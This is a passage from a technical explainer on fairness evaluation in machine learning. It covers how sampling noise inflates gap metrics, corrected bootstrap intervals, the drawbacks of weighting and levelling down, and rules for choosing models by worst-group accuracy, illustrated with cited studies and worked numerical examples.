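Other tools leave the summarising to the user. TensorFlow's *Fairness Indicators* displays each group's results next to those of a baseline group that the user picks, with optional confidence intervals. *fairmetrics*, by Gao, Smith and colleagues, provides confidence intervals for many fairness metrics, but only for attributes with two groups. *OxonFair* (2024) names Fairlearn and AIF360 as the two most popular toolkits that work with scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library.

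Two toolkits can produce different results for the same model because they use different base metrics. AIF360 calculates its entropy index from a "benefit" given to each person rather than from accuracy. The benefit is 1 for a correct prediction, 2 for a false positive and 0 for a false negative, which assumes that a positive prediction is good for the person. The between-group index compares the groups' average benefits. If a model wrongly accepts 10% of a group and wrongly rejects another 10%, the average is still 1, the same as for a group with no errors. A developer who wants to know whether the model makes more mistakes for one group needs a different metric.

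### Why chance makes gaps look larger

Suppose a model is exactly 90% accurate for every group. The measured accuracies will still differ, because each comes from a limited number of people. The true max-min difference is zero, and a measured difference cannot be negative, so chance can only make the measured difference too large.

Lum and colleagues show that the same problem affects every metric in the table, even when real gaps exist. For variance, they can calculate exactly how large the exaggeration is on average. Write each measured accuracy as the true value plus a chance error:

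Yₖ = μₖ + eₖ

The errors average zero over repeated samples, and the error for group *k* has variance σₖ², the square of its standard error. If the errors are independent, the expected squared distance between a group's measured accuracy and the average is

E[(Yₖ − Ȳ)²] = (μₖ − μ̄)² + Var(eₖ − ē)

The first term is the real difference. The second is the extra spread from chance, and it is never negative. Added up over all the groups, the second term comes to ((K − 1)/K) Σσₖ². The formula for variance divides by K − 1, which leaves

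expected observed variance = true variance + (1/K) Σσₖ²

So the observed variance is too high by the average squared standard error. The developer can estimate the standard errors and subtract that average. The statistician William Cochran introduced this correction in 1954, and researchers later used it to combine the results of separate studies.

In the running example, the squared standard errors are 0.00006 for A, 0.00018 for B, 0.00042 for C and 0.0032 for D. Their average is 0.00097, so the corrected variance is

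0.00277 − 0.00097 = 0.00180

About a third of the observed variance is therefore expected from chance. Subtracting it reduces the standard deviation from 5.3 points to 4.2. Group D accounts for 83% of this correction, although it contains 2.5% of the people tested.

The correction is right on average, but any single estimate can still be far from the true value. It can also be negative, which is impossible for a true variance. Lum and colleagues replace negative estimates with zero, which makes the results easier to interpret but makes the average estimate slightly too high again. The max-min difference has no equally simple correction.

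### Why more groups can look less fair

The exaggeration depends on how many people are in each group, so comparing one attribute with another is risky. Suppose a developer tests a model on 5,000 people, split evenly into either 15 age groups or 40 language groups, and the model is 90% accurate for every group.

Each age group has about 333 people, so its accuracy has a standard error of 1.6 points. Each language group has 125 people, which gives a standard error of 2.7 points. On average, the max-min difference would be about 6 points by age and 12 points by language. The developer might conclude that the model works worse for some languages when its true accuracy is the same for every group.

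Lum and colleagues tested this with simulated data. They divided 5,000 people evenly into 5 to 150 groups and spread the groups' true accuracies evenly between 0.9 and some lower limit. They tried several lower limits, including 0.9 itself, which gives every group the same true accuracy. Across 1,000 repetitions of each setting, every metric in the table was too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups.

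That pattern partly reflects the design, because more groups always meant fewer people in each. With real data, an attribute with a few groups of very uneven size can be more misleading than one with many groups of moderate size.

Intersectional groups make the problem worse. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) get 2,592 groups by combining three two-valued attributes, a three-valued one, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities. A test set of 5,000 people would average about two people per group.

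*Intersectional Fairness* (2023) proposes comparing the observed variance between groups with the variance that chance alone would produce, rather than with zero. It proves that even if a model selects every group at the same true rate, the observed variance grows exponentially as the evaluator combines more attributes. Each added two-valued attribute, for example, doubles the number of groups and halves the number of people in each, which doubles the variance from chance.

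The exaggeration matters less when a developer compares candidate models on one attribute with the same test set. The groups and their sizes stay the same, so models with similar accuracy get similar amounts of extra variance. But if one model is right 95% of the time for every group and another 80% of the time, chance adds more than three times as much variance to the second, because p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, is 0.16 instead of 0.0475. An uncorrected metric would then make the second model look less fair, even though neither model's true accuracy differs between groups.

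### Why ordinary uncertainty intervals fail

A developer can show how noisy a summary metric is by putting an interval around it. A common method is the bootstrap, which treats the test set as a stand-in for the population. The software draws people from the test set at random, allowing repeats, until it has a new sample of the same size. It calculates the metric on that sample, then repeats both steps hundreds of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

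Fairlearn uses a simple version of this method. Its *Confidence Interval Estimation* advises users to treat wide intervals as a sign that they need more data, and not to treat overlapping intervals as evidence of equality.

The method has a more serious problem when the metric measures differences between groups. The measured accuracies already contain chance errors, and resampling adds more. In the running example, the observed variance is 0.00277 and resampling adds another 0.00097, so the uncorrected variance would average about 0.0037 across bootstrap samples. Subtracting the usual correction from each sample's variance only brings the average back to about 0.0028, the original uncorrected estimate.

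Lum and colleagues therefore subtract enough to cover both sets of errors. For a bootstrap sample in which group *k* has *nₖ* people and accuracy *Yₖ\**, the double correction uses

2Yₖ\*(1 − Yₖ\*)/nₖ − Yₖ\*(1 − Yₖ\*)/nₖ²

in place of the usual squared standard error. This is almost twice as large for all but the smallest groups. In the running example, it brings the average across bootstrap samples down to about 0.00185, close to the corrected estimate of 0.00180.

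Lum and colleagues checked the intervals by simulating 5,000 people in 100 groups. The groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The groups' true accuracies were either all 0.80 or spread evenly from 0.1 to 0.9. The table shows the percentage of 95% intervals that contained the true variance in 1,000 repetitions.

| Group sizes | True accuracies | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
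|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.7 |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0 | 0.0 | 99.3 |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4 | 67.6 | 94.9 |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4 | 60.4 | 93.0 |

When the model treated every group equally, neither the uncorrected method nor the single correction ever produced an interval that included zero. A developer relying on either would have wrongly found unfairness every time.

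The uncorrected method failed even when the real gaps between groups were large. With unequal accuracies and equal group sizes, the true variance was 0.055, and the two sets of chance errors added only about 0.008, but this was enough to put most intervals above the true value. The double-corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in both cases with real gaps. With no real gaps, they contained it more than 95% of the time, probably because setting negative values to zero lets many intervals reach exactly zero.

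The simulations covered one type of bootstrap and one way of generating results. Lum and colleagues mention other methods for estimating variance between groups that nobody had compared for this purpose. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that bootstrap intervals are unreliable when samples are extremely small, and the double correction cannot fix that. In a group of one person, every bootstrap sample contains the same person, so the group appears to have no uncertainty. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) proposes a Bayesian test for very small groups and a standard large-sample test for larger ones.

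### A gap that the correction removed

The correction can change the conclusion drawn from real data. Lum and colleagues used the Adult income dataset, which has records of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census. They trained a model on 70% of the records to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, and tested it on the rest, where its overall accuracy was 87.3%.

The test set was divided into five racial groups and eight age groups. White people made up 86% of it, and American Indian and Eskimo people made up 0.9%. About 15 people (0.1%) were over 85, and the true positive rate for that age group is calculated from only the high earners among them.

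The uncorrected intervals for the variance in true positive rates excluded zero for both race and age, so a developer would have concluded with high confidence that the model missed high earners more often in some groups than in others. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both.

The small groups had too few high earners to show whether real gaps existed. Someone who believed the first result might retrain the model to close the gaps, possibly making it less accurate for everyone, while someone who had seen the second would look for more data on the small groups.

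### Dropping or down-weighting small groups

A simpler way to reduce noise is to leave small groups out. FairBench's tutorial includes a group of one person, on which accuracy can only be 0 or 1, and recommends skipping groups with fewer than ten people. Lum and colleagues object that excluding people from the analysis can marginalise them further.

Another option is to keep every group but give small ones less weight. Michael Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap from the overall result by the group's share of the population. In the running example, D is about 10.7 points below overall accuracy and has a share of 0.025, which gives a weighted gap of 0.0027. A is 1.3 points above overall accuracy, but its share of 0.6 gives it a weighted gap of 0.0078. The weighted metric therefore ranks A, the best-served group, as the largest problem.

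Himmelreich and colleagues argue that weighting each group's gap by its share of the population sets a lower standard for small groups, which often include people who already face discrimination. If the largest acceptable weighted gap is 0.01, the weighted gap for a group that makes up less than 1% of the population can never exceed it, even if the model is wrong about everyone in the group.

The weighting can also discourage developers from collecting more data from small groups. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall, a gap of 0.70. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer adds people from the group until it makes up 20% of the data, and both accuracies stay the same, the weighted gap rises to 0.14, which is 20 times higher even though the model is no worse.

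Himmelreich and colleagues suggest testing whether every group reaches a minimum level instead of whether all groups are equal. In their cautious version, a group passes only if the lower end of its interval, 1.64 standard errors below the estimate, is above that minimum. Group D has the lowest lower end of the four groups, 0.71, which the developer can use as the summary. This figure does not include any correction for testing several groups. If the developer tested 200 people from D and the accuracy stayed at 0.80, the larger sample alone would raise the figure to 0.75.

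They also describe an optimistic version, which assumes the model is acceptable unless the data show otherwise. It uses the upper end of the interval, which is 0.89 for D. With 200 people, this would fall to 0.85, so a developer could get a better score by testing fewer people. The cautious version is safer when developers choose how many people to test.

### What the number leaves out

Even a perfectly measured summary metric can lead to a bad choice. The difference between groups scoring 0.92 and 0.80 is the same as between groups scoring 0.82 and 0.70, although both groups are worse off in the second case. The difference also stays the same if the two groups swap scores, so it cannot show whether the lower-scoring group already faces discrimination.

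The next table compares the model in the running example with three invented alternatives.

| Model | A | B | C | D | Overall accuracy | Max-min difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.907 | 0.12 |
| Every group gains | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.947 | 0.13 |
| Three groups lose | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.883 | 0.09 |
| All groups at 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.00 |

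A tuner that minimised the max-min difference would pick the last model, which is worse than the original for three groups and no better for D. It would rank the second model lowest, even though that model is the best of the four for every group.

Philosophers call making some people worse off without helping anyone else "levelling down". *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that defining fairness as equality, as the field usually does, has led to avoidable harm of this kind. Some people value equality for its own sake and would see something good in the last model. But a developer who chose it should do so deliberately, and the max-min difference alone would not show that it made some people worse off without helping anyone.

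Relative metrics can also mislead by getting worse when every gap shrinks. *Dataset-level Fairness Metrics* warns about applying an inequality index to a list of gaps. Suppose three pairs of groups have gaps of 2, 4 and 6 points under one model, and 1, 3 and 4 points under another. Every gap is smaller under the second model, but the generalised entropy index with α = 2 rises from 0.083 to 0.109 because the second set of gaps is more uneven relative to its average.

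Merging groups before calculating a metric can also hide information. *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations* (2025) argues that using one fairness number to guide development can be counterproductive if the number is too rough, for example because an attribute's values have been merged into only two groups. If a developer merged groups B, C and D, their combined accuracy would be 710 out of 800, or 0.89. The difference from A would then be only 3 points, and D's result would no longer be shown separately.

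A developer can avoid some of these mistakes by recording the group accuracies behind each summary. This takes almost no extra work because the software has already calculated them. The developer can then use the summary to narrow hundreds of candidates to a few, and read the full table for those. Fairlearn's *Performing a Fairness Assessment* also suggests reporting the worst group's result when the goal is a minimum quality of service for everyone, as in speech recognition.

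### The AUC Gap

One summary metric has gained some use in education. In *Cross-Institutional Transfer Learning for Educational Models*, Gardner, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied models that predict whether first-year students will return the following autumn. At one of the four American universities, 98% of students returned, so accuracy would have been a poor measure of how well a model identified the few who left.

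They therefore used AUROC, the ranking measure from the chest X-ray example, which they call AUC. The AUC Gap is the max-min difference with AUC as the base metric:

AUC Gap = highest group AUC − lowest group AUC

Gardner and colleagues calculated this gap for four groups defined by sex and whether a student belonged to an underrepresented minority. They compared models trained at the same university, models trained elsewhere and combinations of the two. In 17 of the 24 cases, the model did worst for women who were not from an underrepresented minority. The gap does not show which group did worst, so a developer who saw only that number might well have guessed a different group.

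Averaging the predictions of models from other universities generally gave a higher overall AUC than using only one of those models, while the gap stayed about the same. This suggests that more than one group benefited, but a developer who compared only the AUC Gap would have had no reason to choose averaging. Gardner and colleagues also found no association between overall AUC and the gap after accounting for the university and the method.

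The gaps were larger between groups defined by both sex and minority status than between groups defined by either alone, although the smaller groups would have raised the max-min difference anyway. The gap was statistically significant in 20 of the 24 cases. That count may be too high if the test did not account for using the data to choose the best and worst groups. With four equally large groups and no real gaps, an ordinary test of the best against the worst would find a significant difference about 20% of the time, not 5%.

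Lee, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Consistent Measure of Model Bias*, recommended the AUC Gap to teams developing mathematics software for middle schools in low-income areas. The AUC Gap works for any number of groups. Using it as a common measure let the teams compare results even though they used many kinds of model and could not easily share pupils' data.

AUC is undefined for a group in which everyone has the same outcome, so very small groups often drop out of the calculation. The metric also cannot be used on free text, such as a chatbot's replies. It can also fail to show a gap at the one cut-off in use, as happened with the chest X-rays.

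### Combining the gap with overall performance

Since a gap metric ignores how well the model works, some researchers combine it with a measure of overall performance. Han and colleagues describe a method for language models called distance to the optimal point, or DTO. The developer plots each candidate on a chart with performance on one axis and fairness on the other, and picks the one nearest the ideal corner. If both scales run from 0 to 1, the distance is

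DTO = √( (1 − performance)² + (1 − fairness)² )

If performance is overall accuracy and fairness is 1 minus the max-min difference, the original model in the running example has a DTO of √(0.093² + 0.12²), or 0.152. The model that improves every group scores 0.140, and the one with all groups at 0.80 scores 0.200. Lower is better, so DTO ranks the best of the four models first and the completely levelled one last.

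But DTO does not rule out levelling down. The model that makes three groups worse and leaves D unchanged has a DTO of 0.148, slightly better than the original's 0.152, because its smaller gap outweighs its lower accuracy. By default, DTO also gives equal weight to a point of performance and a point of fairness, which is a judgement about the product. A developer could change the weights, but would then have to justify them.

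How researchers combine the two measures can affect which method appears best. Han and colleagues compared four ways of reducing bias in a model that predicts people's professions from short biographies. The data covered 28 professions and four groups defined by gender and economic status. Each method has a setting that controls the trade-off between performance and fairness. They picked a setting using one of seven rules, such as the highest performance, the greatest fairness, or the highest performance among models that improved fairness by at least 5 points. They then calculated the DTO of the chosen model on the test set.

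Each of the four methods came first under at least one rule, so someone who reported only one rule could have recommended any of them. INLP, for example, had the best DTO (0.419) when the rule was to maximise performance and the worst (0.702) when it was to maximise fairness.

Han and colleagues propose comparing methods across all their settings by drawing a curve through the best combinations of performance and fairness that each method can reach, then measuring the area under it. On this measure, a method called DADV narrowly beat one called A-ADV, 44.5 to 44.0. Their curves cross, so which method is better depends on how much performance the developer is willing to give up. The area under the curve can help a researcher compare methods, but a developer can release only one model and still has to choose a point on the curve.

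## Choosing models by overall accuracy or by the worst group's accuracy

Gap metrics take some trouble to calculate and interpret, so many developers use a simpler rule. Some keep the candidate model with the highest overall accuracy and assume that every group benefits. Others compare candidates by their lowest group accuracy and keep the one that scores highest. Developers can also use either rule to decide when to stop training, because every checkpoint is a candidate.

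### Overall accuracy as a stand-in for group results

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 practitioners whose AI projects spanned 23 countries. Eleven inferred fairness from standard performance metrics such as accuracy or F1, twelve did little or no fairness evaluation, and only three used metrics designed to compare groups or individuals. One practitioner said of a Covid-19 dataset that "if accuracy is greater than 80%, then the model is fair". Twenty-six interviews cannot show how common this view is, but both junior and senior staff relied on standard metrics.

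Suppose the developer in the running example has three candidate models and a validation set with the same mix of people as before: 1,200 in group A, 500 in B, 250 in C and 50 in D.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.907 | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.919 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.900 | 0.86 |

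A developer who chooses by overall accuracy will keep the second candidate, which is wrong about two in every five people in group D. Group A has 24 times as many people as D, so a one-point gain for A offsets a 24-point loss for D.

Real models can fail in the same way. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) trained a model in the ordinary way to tell whether celebrities in photographs had blond hair. The model was right for 95.6% of photographs overall but only 47.2% of those of blond men, who made up 0.9% of the training photographs. Research of this kind usually defines groups by an attribute and the correct answer together, so the accuracy for blond men is the true positive rate for men.

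Overall accuracy is sometimes a good guide. If one model is more accurate for every group, it will also be more accurate overall, and NIST found that the most equitable face-search algorithms were also among the most accurate. But a developer who has only the overall figure cannot tell whether the model with the higher accuracy also does well for every group.

### Overall scores and language models

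For a language model, the overall metric is often a benchmark score or perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text (lower is better). Two recent studies found that the gap between groups can grow while these metrics look good.

In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) tested saved checkpoints of Pythia-6.9b, the largest model they studied. They gave it sentences containing two occupations and a pronoun referring to one of them, then asked whether the gender of the person in one of the occupations was "male", "female" or "not specified". Each time, they measured how far the model's probabilities were from complete confidence in the correct answer.

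Up to about 80,000 training steps, the model did about equally well whether the right answer was "male" or "female". After that, it became more accurate and more confident on "male" than on "female". Stopping training at that point would have cut the gap on the paper's measure from 0.73 to 0.05 and lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction benchmark, by 1.7%. An older measure, which counts only whether the model picks the stereotyped answer, barely changed.

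This result comes from one model and one dataset. The five repetitions changed only the order of the answer options, so they cannot show whether another training run would turn at the same step, and bias scores for Pythia models vary widely between seeds. Patel and colleagues also point out that stopping training early to reduce the gender gap could widen another gap.

*The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports experiments in which language models trained repeatedly on synthetic versions of short professional biographies. Demographic disparities widened even when perplexity improved, so a developer who tracked only perplexity would have thought the model was getting better. The disparities widened most when models kept training on their own output.

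### Selecting by the worst group

To select by worst-group accuracy, the developer calculates each group's accuracy on the validation set, takes the lowest, and repeats this for every candidate. The developer then keeps the candidate with the highest minimum. If *Yₖ(m)* is candidate *m*'s measured accuracy for group *k*, the rule is

choose the *m* that maximises minₖ *Yₖ(m)*

In the table above, that is the third candidate. Unlike the max-min difference, the worst group's accuracy never improves merely because the better-served groups get worse. It also does not fall when they get worse, as long as they stay above the minimum. A model with every group at 0.80 would tie with the first candidate, so the developer should break ties by overall accuracy.

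*Just Train Twice* shows how much the selection rule can matter. Its method trains a model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and then trains a second model on data in which those examples appear many times. The first model's mistakes should include many people from badly served groups, so the training data needs no group labels. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues compared the method with two others that also train without group labels. CVaR DRO concentrates on whichever examples currently have the largest errors, and Learning from Failure uses one deliberately biased model to find hard examples for another.

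Each method was tuned twice on the validation set, once for average accuracy and once for worst-group accuracy. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the test set, in per cent. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs in which water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land.

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned on average | Waterbirds, tuned on worst group | CelebA, tuned on average | CelebA, tuned on worst group |
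|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0 | 75.9 | 36.1 | 64.4 |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1 | 78.0 | 24.4 | 77.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5 | 86.7 | 40.6 | 81.1 |

On CelebA, the hair-colour task, ordinary training reached 47.2%. Two of the three methods beat that figure by at least 30 points when tuned for worst-group accuracy, but all three fell below it when tuned for average accuracy. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and weaker regularisation, which discourages a model from memorising its training data.

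Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) ran a broader comparison in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, testing seven methods on two image datasets and two text datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of hyperparameters, with five runs of each. The next table shows worst-group test accuracy averaged over the datasets. The last column subtracts the drop they measured when they selected models by average validation accuracy.

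| Training method | Uses group labels in training | Selected by worst group | Selected by average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 73.5 | 57.9 |
| Just Train Twice | No | 74.1 | 54.4 |
| Sampling each class equally often | No | 76.2 | 63.1 |
| Discarding data until classes are equal in size | No | 69.6 | 45.2 |
| Sampling each group equally often | Yes | 78.4 | 61.2 |
| Discarding data until groups are equal in size | Yes | 78.8 | 68.4 |
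| Group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with larger errors | Yes | 80.5 | 65.6 |

Every method in the third column beat every method in the fourth. Ordinary training did better when models were chosen by the worst group's accuracy than Group DRO did when they were chosen by overall accuracy, even though Group DRO had group labels for all its training data. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels are most valuable in the validation set. This helps developers with small budgets, because a validation set is usually much smaller than a training set and so costs less to label.

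On CelebA, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 47.2% for Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues and 79.7% for Idrissi and colleagues, although both teams chose their settings by that measure. They searched different settings, which probably explains much of the difference. Some of the improvement that papers credit to a special training method may therefore come from a more thorough search.

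Researchers use these datasets because ordinary training fails badly on them. A model that learns to recognise water instead of water birds will have high average accuracy but fail on the exceptions, such as water birds on land. On data without such a strong shortcut, selecting by average accuracy would probably reduce worst-group accuracy by less than the 10 to 24 points in the table.

### When to stop training

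Idrissi and colleagues also tracked worst-group accuracy during training. It peaked early and then declined for Group DRO and for the methods that sample classes or groups equally often. On Waterbirds, where training could run for 360 epochs, the best checkpoint came at epoch 3 for equal group sampling and epoch 6 for Group DRO. For the method that discards data until the groups are equal in size, the best checkpoint came at about epoch 175, and worst-group accuracy stayed much steadier over long runs.

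Memorisation is a likely reason for the decline. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs in Waterbirds show a water bird on land. Sampling the four groups equally often means showing the model those 56 photographs over and over. Some models eventually got every training example in the worst group right but still made many mistakes on new examples from that group.

A developer who trains for a fixed number of epochs and measures group results only at the end could therefore miss the best checkpoint by a wide margin. Measuring them at every epoch solves this but makes adaptive overfitting more likely, especially for a small group.

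### What the other groups may lose

Improving accuracy for the worst group can reduce it for other groups. On CelebA, Just Train Twice raised worst-group accuracy from 47.2% to 81.1% but lowered average accuracy from 95.6% to 88.0%. In 10,000 photographs with the same mix of groups as the training data, about 85 would show blond men, the worst group. The model would make about 29 fewer mistakes on those photographs but about 760 more mistakes in total.

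Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how the mistakes affect people. It is hard to defend for a hair-colour classifier, but it might be easy to justify if the 85 people were patients whose disease the first model usually missed, and the extra mistakes were false alarms that a second test could clear up. A better trade may also be possible when the training data has group labels. Group DRO, which needs those labels, reached 88.9% for the worst group and 92.9% on average, both higher than Just Train Twice.

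The rule also works badly when accuracy for the worst group cannot improve, as when a disease shows up less clearly on that group's scans. The developer would then choose between candidate models based on small, mostly random differences in that group's accuracy and ignore real improvements for other groups.

The goal in multi-group learning, the field in which Zhang and colleagues work, is for a model's error on each group to be close to the lowest error that any model in a reference set achieves on that group. Developers could select models in a similar way, by comparing each candidate with the best result any candidate achieves for each group. A group that no candidate serves well would then no longer dominate the choice. In the running example, the best results are 0.94, 0.92, 0.88 and 0.86. The first candidate's largest shortfall is 6 points, the second's is 26 and the third's is 3,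 so the third would still be chosen. When a group is small, though, the best result for it will often be due to luck.

### When the smallest group is too small

Suppose two candidates have true accuracies of 0.80 and 0.85 for group D, and D is the worst group for both. With 50 people from D in the validation set, the standard error of the difference is about 7.6 percentage points if the candidates' errors are independent. A developer choosing by the worst group's accuracy would pick the worse candidate about a quarter of the time. With 500 people, this would happen about 2% of the time. Candidates that make many of the same mistakes are easier to tell apart, but a small sample can still lead to the wrong choice.

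Like the max-min difference, the worst group's measured accuracy becomes less reliable as the number of groups grows. In the earlier example of 40 language groups, all with a true accuracy of 90%, the lowest measured accuracy would be about 84% on average. Chance would determine which group scored lowest, so a developer who tried to improve the model for that group would be responding to noise.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of sample size with synthetic data. Each model had to predict a number from a position on a line, and the groups were overlapping stretches of that line. To make the two goals conflict, the researchers arranged the data so that one possible correction to the model reduced the total error but made predictions worse for the smallest group. They tuned four methods by total loss, a measure of error over all the data, and by the worst group's loss, and repeated this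 20 times.

With 26,000 training points, tuning on the worst group helped that group, and tuning on the total loss gave a lower total loss. The exception was Sleeping Expert, a randomised method, for which tuning on the worst group raised the total loss substantially and helped that group only slightly.

With 260 points, tuning on the worst-group loss became unreliable. For Sleeping Expert, it produced a higher worst-group loss than tuning on the total loss did. Zhang and colleagues advise developers who have plenty of validation data to tune on the measure they care about. They say the total loss is often more reliable when validation data is limited.

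The advice fits the arithmetic above, but the experiment is narrow evidence for it. Models trained on 260 points also vary more, so the result does not isolate the effect of noisy validation scores. There is no fixed sample size at which the advice changes, because that depends on how much the candidate models differ. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues reduced the Waterbirds validation set to 119 photographs and still reached 86.9% accuracy for the worst group, about the same as with the full set. With about 60 photographs, accuracy fell to 76.0%. Their candidates could differ by tens of percentage points, which even a rough measurement can detect, whereas two nearly finished versions of a product may differ by only one or two.

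### Rules between the average and the minimum

A developer can reduce the noise by looking at several badly served groups instead of one. A simple way is to rank the groups by accuracy and use the one at the 10th percentile, which does worse than about 90% of the others. Another borrows discounted cumulative gain (DCG) from research on search engines. The developer sorts the groups from worst to best and adds up their error rates with falling weights:

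DCG = Σ errorᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

The worst group has a weight of 1, the second-worst 0.63 and the third-worst 0.5. In the running example, the first candidate's three worst groups give it a score of 0.20 + 0.12 × 0.63 + 0.10 × 0.5, or about 0.33. The third candidate scores 0.27, which is better because lower scores are better.

*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared these rules on 16 versions of a model that predicts star ratings from the text of reviews. Each reviewer counted as a group, so each validation set had between 523 and 1,334 groups, and the test sets contained only new reviewers. The researchers ranked the 16 versions by each rule on the validation set, then measured how far each ranking was from the versions' ranking by worst-group accuracy on the test set.

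| Selection rule | Amazon | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group | 27.0 | 14.5 | 15.3 |
| Average over groups | 27.0 | 15.9 | 12.9 |
| 10th percentile | 23.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 |
| DCG over the lowest 10 percentiles | 20.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| DCG over the lowest 50 percentiles | 24.0 | 15.0 | 12.2 |

A distance of zero would mean identical rankings, and two unrelated rankings of 16 models would typically be about 26 apart. So worst-group accuracy on the Amazon validation set was useless for predicting worst-group accuracy on new reviewers. The 10th percentile was a better predictor on Amazon, but it was worse than the worst group on IMDB and worse than the average on Yelp. DCG did best on all three datasets, though the best number of percentiles to include varied.

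Ties were another problem. Six of the 16 candidates tied on worst-group accuracy, and seven tied on 10th-percentile accuracy. Ties are likely because accuracy on one person's 25 reviews can change only in steps of 4 percentage points. DCG rarely produces ties because it combines results from many groups.

The comparison is limited because the lowest accuracy among several hundred reviewers in the test set depends partly on chance, so even a perfect selection rule could not have predicted the order of the candidates exactly. The 16 candidates also came from a single training method.

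Percentile rules suit groups like these reviewers, who are numerous and more or less interchangeable, but are harder to justify for demographic groups. With 40 demographic groups, a developer using the 10th percentile would not notice if accuracy for the worst two or three fell to zero. If there are only four groups, the 10th percentile is practically the same as the minimum.

### When nobody has recorded the groups

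Without group labels in the validation set, a developer cannot calculate worst-group accuracy, but software may be able to find substitute groups. In *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a method that divides each picture into regions and sorts them into recurring "concepts", such as trees or water. Each combination of a concept and a correct answer counts as a group. They trained models to give rare concepts more attention and compared three ways to decide when to stop training.

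Stopping training according to human group labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on CelebA, compared with 89.2% for the inferred groups and 81.1% for average accuracy. The difference between the first two is within the variation between runs, so the inferred groups worked about as well as human labels. On Waterbirds, average accuracy did as well as human labels, at 90.6%, and the inferred groups reached 89.0%. The inferred groups were also no better than average accuracy on a set of coloured digits. This method already balances concepts during training, so a poor stopping rule may do less damage than it would with other methods.

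A cruder approach is to treat the examples a model gets wrong as a group. In *Just Train Twice*, the first model's mistakes on CelebA included 94.7% of the worst group. But that group made up only 9.4% of the mistakes, so accuracy on the misclassified examples would mostly reflect people outside that group.

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) warns that when a model has a large error on an example, the outcome label may be wrong rather than the model's prediction. In the paper's experiments with random label errors added to the training data, Just Train Twice put much of its extra weight on the mislabelled examples. The paper recommends considering only groups that can be described by simple features, such as a picture's background or lighting, because randomly mislabelled examples share no such feature.

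Choosing between candidate models by their accuracy on inferred groups is reasonable when the only alternative is average accuracy. This accuracy does not show how well a model performs for women or older people unless someone checks the inferred groups against real group labels, at least for a small sample.

### Matching the rule to the decision

Overall accuracy is a defensible way to discard clearly poor candidates early, and to choose between candidates when the smallest groups are too small to measure. It is also reasonable to use if earlier full reports on similar models found that the groups' results rose and fell together. Even in these cases, overall accuracy is not evidence that the chosen model performs equally well across groups.

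Worst-group accuracy is the better rule when a serious failure for any group would rule out release, the developer has a handful of groups with a few hundred labelled people in each, and there is some reason to think the worst group can improve. If most groups are tiny, DCG is less sensitive to one unlucky result than worst-group accuracy, but the developer still has to decide how many groups to include.

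A developer can also combine the two simplest rules by setting a minimum accuracy for every group and picking the candidate with the highest overall accuracy among those that reach it. In the running example, a minimum of 0.80 selects the first candidate, which neither rule would have picked alone, and a minimum of 0.85 selects the third. The developer should set the minimum before seeing the results and base it on how much harm the errors would do. For a group as small as D, applying the minimum to the lower end of the interval is safer, as in the cautious test from Himmelreich and colleagues.

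## Estimating group results from fewer labels

A developer can also keep a result for every group but reduce the work each one takes. When people have to grade a model's answers, this mostly means grading fewer answers and recovering some of the lost precision with predictions that are easy to produce or with information from other groups.

### Sampling within groups

The simplest way to use fewer labels is to grade a random sample. Suppose a developer has 20,000 answers from a chatbot, of which 12,000 are for group A, 5,000 for B, 2,500 for C and 500 for D. The mix of people and the accuracies are the same as in the running example. The budget covers 400 human grades.

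A random sample from all the answers would include about 10 for D, so the estimate of D's accuracy would have a standard error of 12.6 percentage points. If the developer instead draws 100 answers at random from each group, D's standard error falls to 4 points, while A's rises from 1.8 to 2.7. The estimate of overall accuracy, reweighted to the groups' real shares, becomes slightly less precise, with its standard error rising from 1.5 to 1.8 points.

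If the developer only wants to know how the model did on these 20,000 answers, the error is smaller still, because grading 100 of D's 500 answers leaves only 400 unknown. With *n* graded answers out of *N*, the squared standard error is

d = (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n

which brings D's standard error down to 3.6 points.

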